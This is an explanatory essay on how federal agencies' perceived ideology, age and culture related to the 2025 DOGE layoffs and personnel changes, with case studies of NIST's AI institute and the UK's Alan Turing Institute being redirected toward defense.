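Two analyses cover many more agencies. The Stanford political scientist Adam Bonica published the first in February 2025. He tested whether how liberal or conservative people in government thought an agency was predicted DOGE layoffs at 123 federal agencies, controlling for budget and number of staff. The ideology scores came from a 2014 survey of more than 1,500 federal executives. Agencies seen as more liberal were more likely to face layoffs, and perceived ideology was by far the best of the three predictors. Budget had a modest effect, and number of staff had no significant effect. Moynihan quotes these results in *Trump and Musk are building a new spoils system* and calls them preliminary because more layoffs were coming.

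The survey was eleven years old by then, and nobody could run a fair new one because experts already knew which agencies Trump had cut. In *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, Wu (2025) instead used three language models, all released before the layoffs began. Wu asked each model three times, for each of the 7,503 possible pairs of the same 123 agencies, which one people perceived as more liberal. A standard formula turned the answers into a score for every agency, with the difference between two agencies' scores equal to the log odds that a model picks the first over the second. The scores' correlations with the old survey were between 0.80 and 0.90.

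Wu updated the list of layoffs to May 2025 and, like Bonica, found that perceived ideology predicted layoffs with all three models' scores, while staff and budget did not. He then scored the agencies on how much people see them as producing or spreading knowledge. The National Science Foundation, the National Institutes of Health, the Education Department, USAID and NASA scored highest. This score also predicted layoffs, even among agencies with the same perceived ideology.

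In the version that uses the 2014 survey, whose scale runs from about −2 for liberal to +2 for conservative, the estimated effect is −1.20, with a standard error of 0.34. The odds of layoffs were therefore about 3.3 times as high (e^1.20) for an agency that looked one point more liberal. If an agency had a 30 percent chance of layoffs, an otherwise similar one that looked a point more liberal would have had a chance of about 59 percent.

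These results have some clear limits:

- An agency counts as cut or not cut, so one that dismissed seventy people looks the same as one that dismissed nearly everybody.
- Only forced layoffs count, although most of the people who left government in 2025 did not go that way.
- Nobody has an independent measure against which to check the knowledge score.
- Wu claims only that these things go together, and not that one caused the other.

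Neither analysis included an agency's age or any measure of its culture, so the direct test has not been done. Founding dates would be easy to add to Bonica's data. Culture would be harder because the ideology score may already reflect it, since outsiders judge an agency's politics partly by what its staff visibly believe. A strong shared outlook could then make an agency easier to identify as an opponent, which is the opposite of what most readers of Wilson expect.

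### Removing the people who carry a culture

Wilson and Kaufman described cultures in agencies where experienced staff stay and recruits learn from them. A president who can change who stays and who joins doesn't need to win an argument with the culture. Lewis (2026), in *President Trump and the Federal Personnel System*, sets out how Trump has gone about this in his second term, and many of the measures are Kaufman's devices in the hands of a new principal:

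- Selection: the administration has asked job applicants to write short essays on their favorite Trump executive order and how they would advance his priorities.
- Promotion: panels of an agency's own executives used to assess candidates for the senior career grades. Trump disbanded them and ordered new ones with political appointees in the chair.
- Assessment: for senior managers, following the president's policies became the most important part of a performance review.
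- Job security: a category called Schedule F would remove protection from dismissal for people in posts that influence policy. The administration expects it to cover up to 50,000 posts.

Trump also fired officials whose fixed terms were supposed to protect them. In Lewis's earlier estimates, agencies with fixed terms tended to last longer. The firings left several boards with too few members to act, including the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from dismissed federal employees, and the board of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the agency Selznick studied.

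Few of the departures were outright dismissals. American University (2026), using the government's personnel data, counts 322,000 people who left federal service in 2025, of whom 24,000, or about 7 percent, left involuntarily. The rest retired, resigned or took the administration's offer of several months' paid leave, often facing possible dismissal if they stayed.

The Justice Department dates from 1870 and had as settled a professional culture as any in government. It fired more than 200 employees in 2025, and thousands more resigned or lost their jobs under pressure, according to the University of Wisconsin Law School's *Layoffs at the Department of Justice are transforming its workforce*. Attorney General Pam Bondi had demanded "zealous representation" in a memo and threatened to discipline dissenters. Erez Reuveni, an immigration lawyer, alleged in a whistleblower complaint that superiors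 had asked him to mislead judges. OPB's *How the Trump administration erased centuries of Justice Department experience* (2026) describes a national security prosecutor named Ben'Ary, who taped a note near his office door as he left, reminding colleagues that they had sworn to follow the facts without fear or favor. Both men acted in keeping with the department's norms, but because they left, they could no longer pass those norms on to colleagues.

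What happens next depends on who fills the empty posts. By June 2026, agencies had hired nearly 20,600 people into the same units and occupations as employees who had taken the resignation offer, often at a more junior level, according to a nonprofit analysis (Government Executive, 2026). In consumer safety inspection, 155 people left and 155 joined. The inspectorate is back to its old size, but its newest members have fewer veterans to learn from, and the new administration chose them.

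The science agencies, by contrast, hired very few people in 2025, no more than 2 percent of their workforce according to APS News. Nearly everyone at NIST or the US Geological Survey at the end of that year had therefore joined under an earlier president. Deep cuts without replacement may do less harm to a culture than smaller cuts followed by careful hiring, because the staff who remain still agree on what the job is. The EPA recovered quickly in 1983 for much the same reason. However, the remaining staff have hardly anyone new to teach, and they will eventually retire.

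### What the least changed agencies had

The agencies that lost few people were mostly doing something the president wanted. The administration exempted defense and national security from its hiring freeze, so the military departments hired 44,050 people in the year to January 2026 and Homeland Security hired 24,784. Customs and Border Protection and Immigration and Customs Enforcement both grew. The Federal Aviation Administration, founded in 1958, and the Transportation Security Administration lost many employees but replaced most of them, so each ended up about 3 percent smaller. This may be partly because voters notice airport queues and flight delays at once.

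The new government also favored some existing tasks over others within agencies. The Forest Service lost more than a quarter of its employees, but the number of people managing wildland fires across the government rose slightly. Nobody had pressed the border agencies to change, so they had no redirection to resist.

Allies in Congress helped protect some local offices. Tom Cole, the Republican who chairs the House Appropriations Committee, said he had worked with the administration to keep Social Security, health and weather offices in his district open. Steven Horsford, a Democratic congressman from Nevada, said nobody had told him when DOGE moved to close a Social Security site in his district. Moynihan cites both cases to argue that protection now depends on party. Lowi and others expected old agencies to last because their users could turn to members of Congress for help, but here that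 worked for only some users.

Congress as a whole did less. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Administration's Radical Personnel Cuts Bypassed Congress and Lacked Transparency* points out that Congress had funded the staff whom the administration removed. By November 2025 the cuts had reached nearly 10 percent, well beyond the roughly 6 percent Trump's own budget had proposed. The courts slowed the cuts but restored little. A judge eventually ruled the mass dismissal of probationary employees illegal, but many of them never got their jobs back.

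### What NIST did for the AI institute

If a new office could benefit from its parent agency's age, the US institute was well placed to do so, because it sat inside an agency whose measurements and standards American industry uses every day.

NIST brought the institute allies it could hardly have made in fifteen months. In March 2025, after the dismissals of probationary staff at NIST, the Telecommunications Industry Association and other trade groups wrote to the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in its defense. Technology associations and groups that work on AI policy sent a second letter. *DOGE Hits NIST, Sparks Industry Concerns* (Broadband Breakfast, 2025) reports both. Commerce had settled for far fewer dismissals than it first threatened several days before either letter, so the letters did not cause that reduction. Three House Democrats had written on 25 February, early enough to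 have had some influence, but they were in the minority. The trade groups' and associations' letters may have discouraged a second round of dismissals, but this is impossible to check.

More than 700 people left NIST in 2025, only about 80 of them through the resignation offer. Its 15 percent loss was larger than the 10 percent APS News gives for the whole government. NIST completed no layoffs that year.

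NIST may have helped most by giving the government an acceptable way to describe the institute's work. When Lutnick removed "safety" from the institute's name, he added "standards", the word most closely associated with NIST. An independent AI safety agency would have had no respectable older purpose to fall back on, and an administration that disliked the word "safety" might have closed it. This is speculation, but it fits what the staff kept doing, mostly testing. NIST's own head could also serve as the institute's acting director when nobody else would stay in the post.

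NIST's influence over the institute it hosted ended where the White House took a direct interest. In June 2026, national security officials told the institute to pause its public reports, and NIST's long habit of publishing made no visible difference. The older agency meanwhile found a way to serve the new administration through units other than the one Lutnick had renamed. In August it joined the Genesis Mission, the administration's effort to speed up science with AI, working through two centers for AI in manufacturing and critical infrastructure (NIST, 2026).

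### The Alan Turing Institute

The obvious British comparison is the Alan Turing Institute, which David Cameron's government set up in 2015 as the national institute for data science. It added AI to its remit in 2017. It is a charity, legally independent of ministers, but depends on public money, including a £100 million grant from the last Conservative government. Its research covered health, the environment and national security.

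In July 2025 Kyle wrote to the Alan Turing Institute's chair, Doug Gurr, that the institute should prioritize defense, national security and "sovereign capabilities", meaning AI that Britain controls itself. He suggested new leadership and tied future investment to delivery of his vision, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*. That month a junior minister, Feryal Clark, told Parliament that the institute was independent and was handling the realignment "internally", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute* (2025). Both of her statements were true, but Kyle's letter shows that legal independence gives little protection to a body that one funder can close.

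The leaders agreed, and in August Gurr promised to "step up at a time of national need" and set up a working group with officials. But he said defense should not be the "sole focus" and that some health and environmental work would continue. He and the chief executive, Jean Innes, also told staff to expect more redundancies and more unrenewed contracts. BBC's *UK's Turing AI Institute responds to staff anger about defence focus* quotes whistleblowers who called the reply "performative".

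Some staff had already complained anonymously to the Charity Commission, accusing the leadership of misusing public funds and presiding over a toxic culture, and warning that the institute could collapse if Kyle withdrew the grant. BBC's *Staff fear UK's Turing AI Institute at risk of collapse* also reports that Helen Margetts and Cosmina Dorobantu, the heads of a successful program on AI in public services, had quit in July. Gurr later said that an independent investigation had upheld none of the claims, according to HR Grapevine (2025).

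Most of the anger at the Turing was aimed at the institute's own managers and began before Kyle's letter, though it looks like resistance. At the end of 2024, 93 employees had signed a letter of no confidence in the leadership. By April 2025 the institute planned to continue only 22 of its 104 projects. With so many projects, it had no obvious single job that could give staff and managers a shared sense of mission. A minister who wanted to redirect the Turing faced a divided body that was already shrinking its program. Its history is therefore weak evidence about what happens to a strong culture, but it does show that an agency can be ten years old without having one.

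Innes announced her resignation on 4 September 2025, and Kyle lost the technology job in a reshuffle the same month. The new direction outlived both of them:

- October 2025: the institute launched a program on defense, national security, health and the environment, and appointed a former RAF air commodore, Blythe Crawford, to review how it could support the government, according to Claridge (2025), in *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*.
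- Early 2026: a review for UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public research funder, asked for a single-purpose mission with national resilience, security and defense at its core. UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* gives its verdict that value for money was "not yet satisfactory".
- May 2026: George Williamson was due to take over as chief executive. Gurr had by then left to chair the competition regulator, as Research Live's *Value for money at the Alan Turing Institute ‘not yet satisfactory'* reported.
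- October 2026: Williamson argued that Britain needed its own AI because foreign suppliers could cut it off, according to Stan (2026), in *UK can’t rely on AI that could be switched off*. The institute was advertising for a scientist to lead work on "sovereign language modelling".
- 30 November 2026: Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026) reported that a follow-up review had found "positive progress".

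The full change took well over a year, and health and environmental research survived at least its first stage. The same minister asked the AI Security Institute to change less, and it lost much less of its old work.
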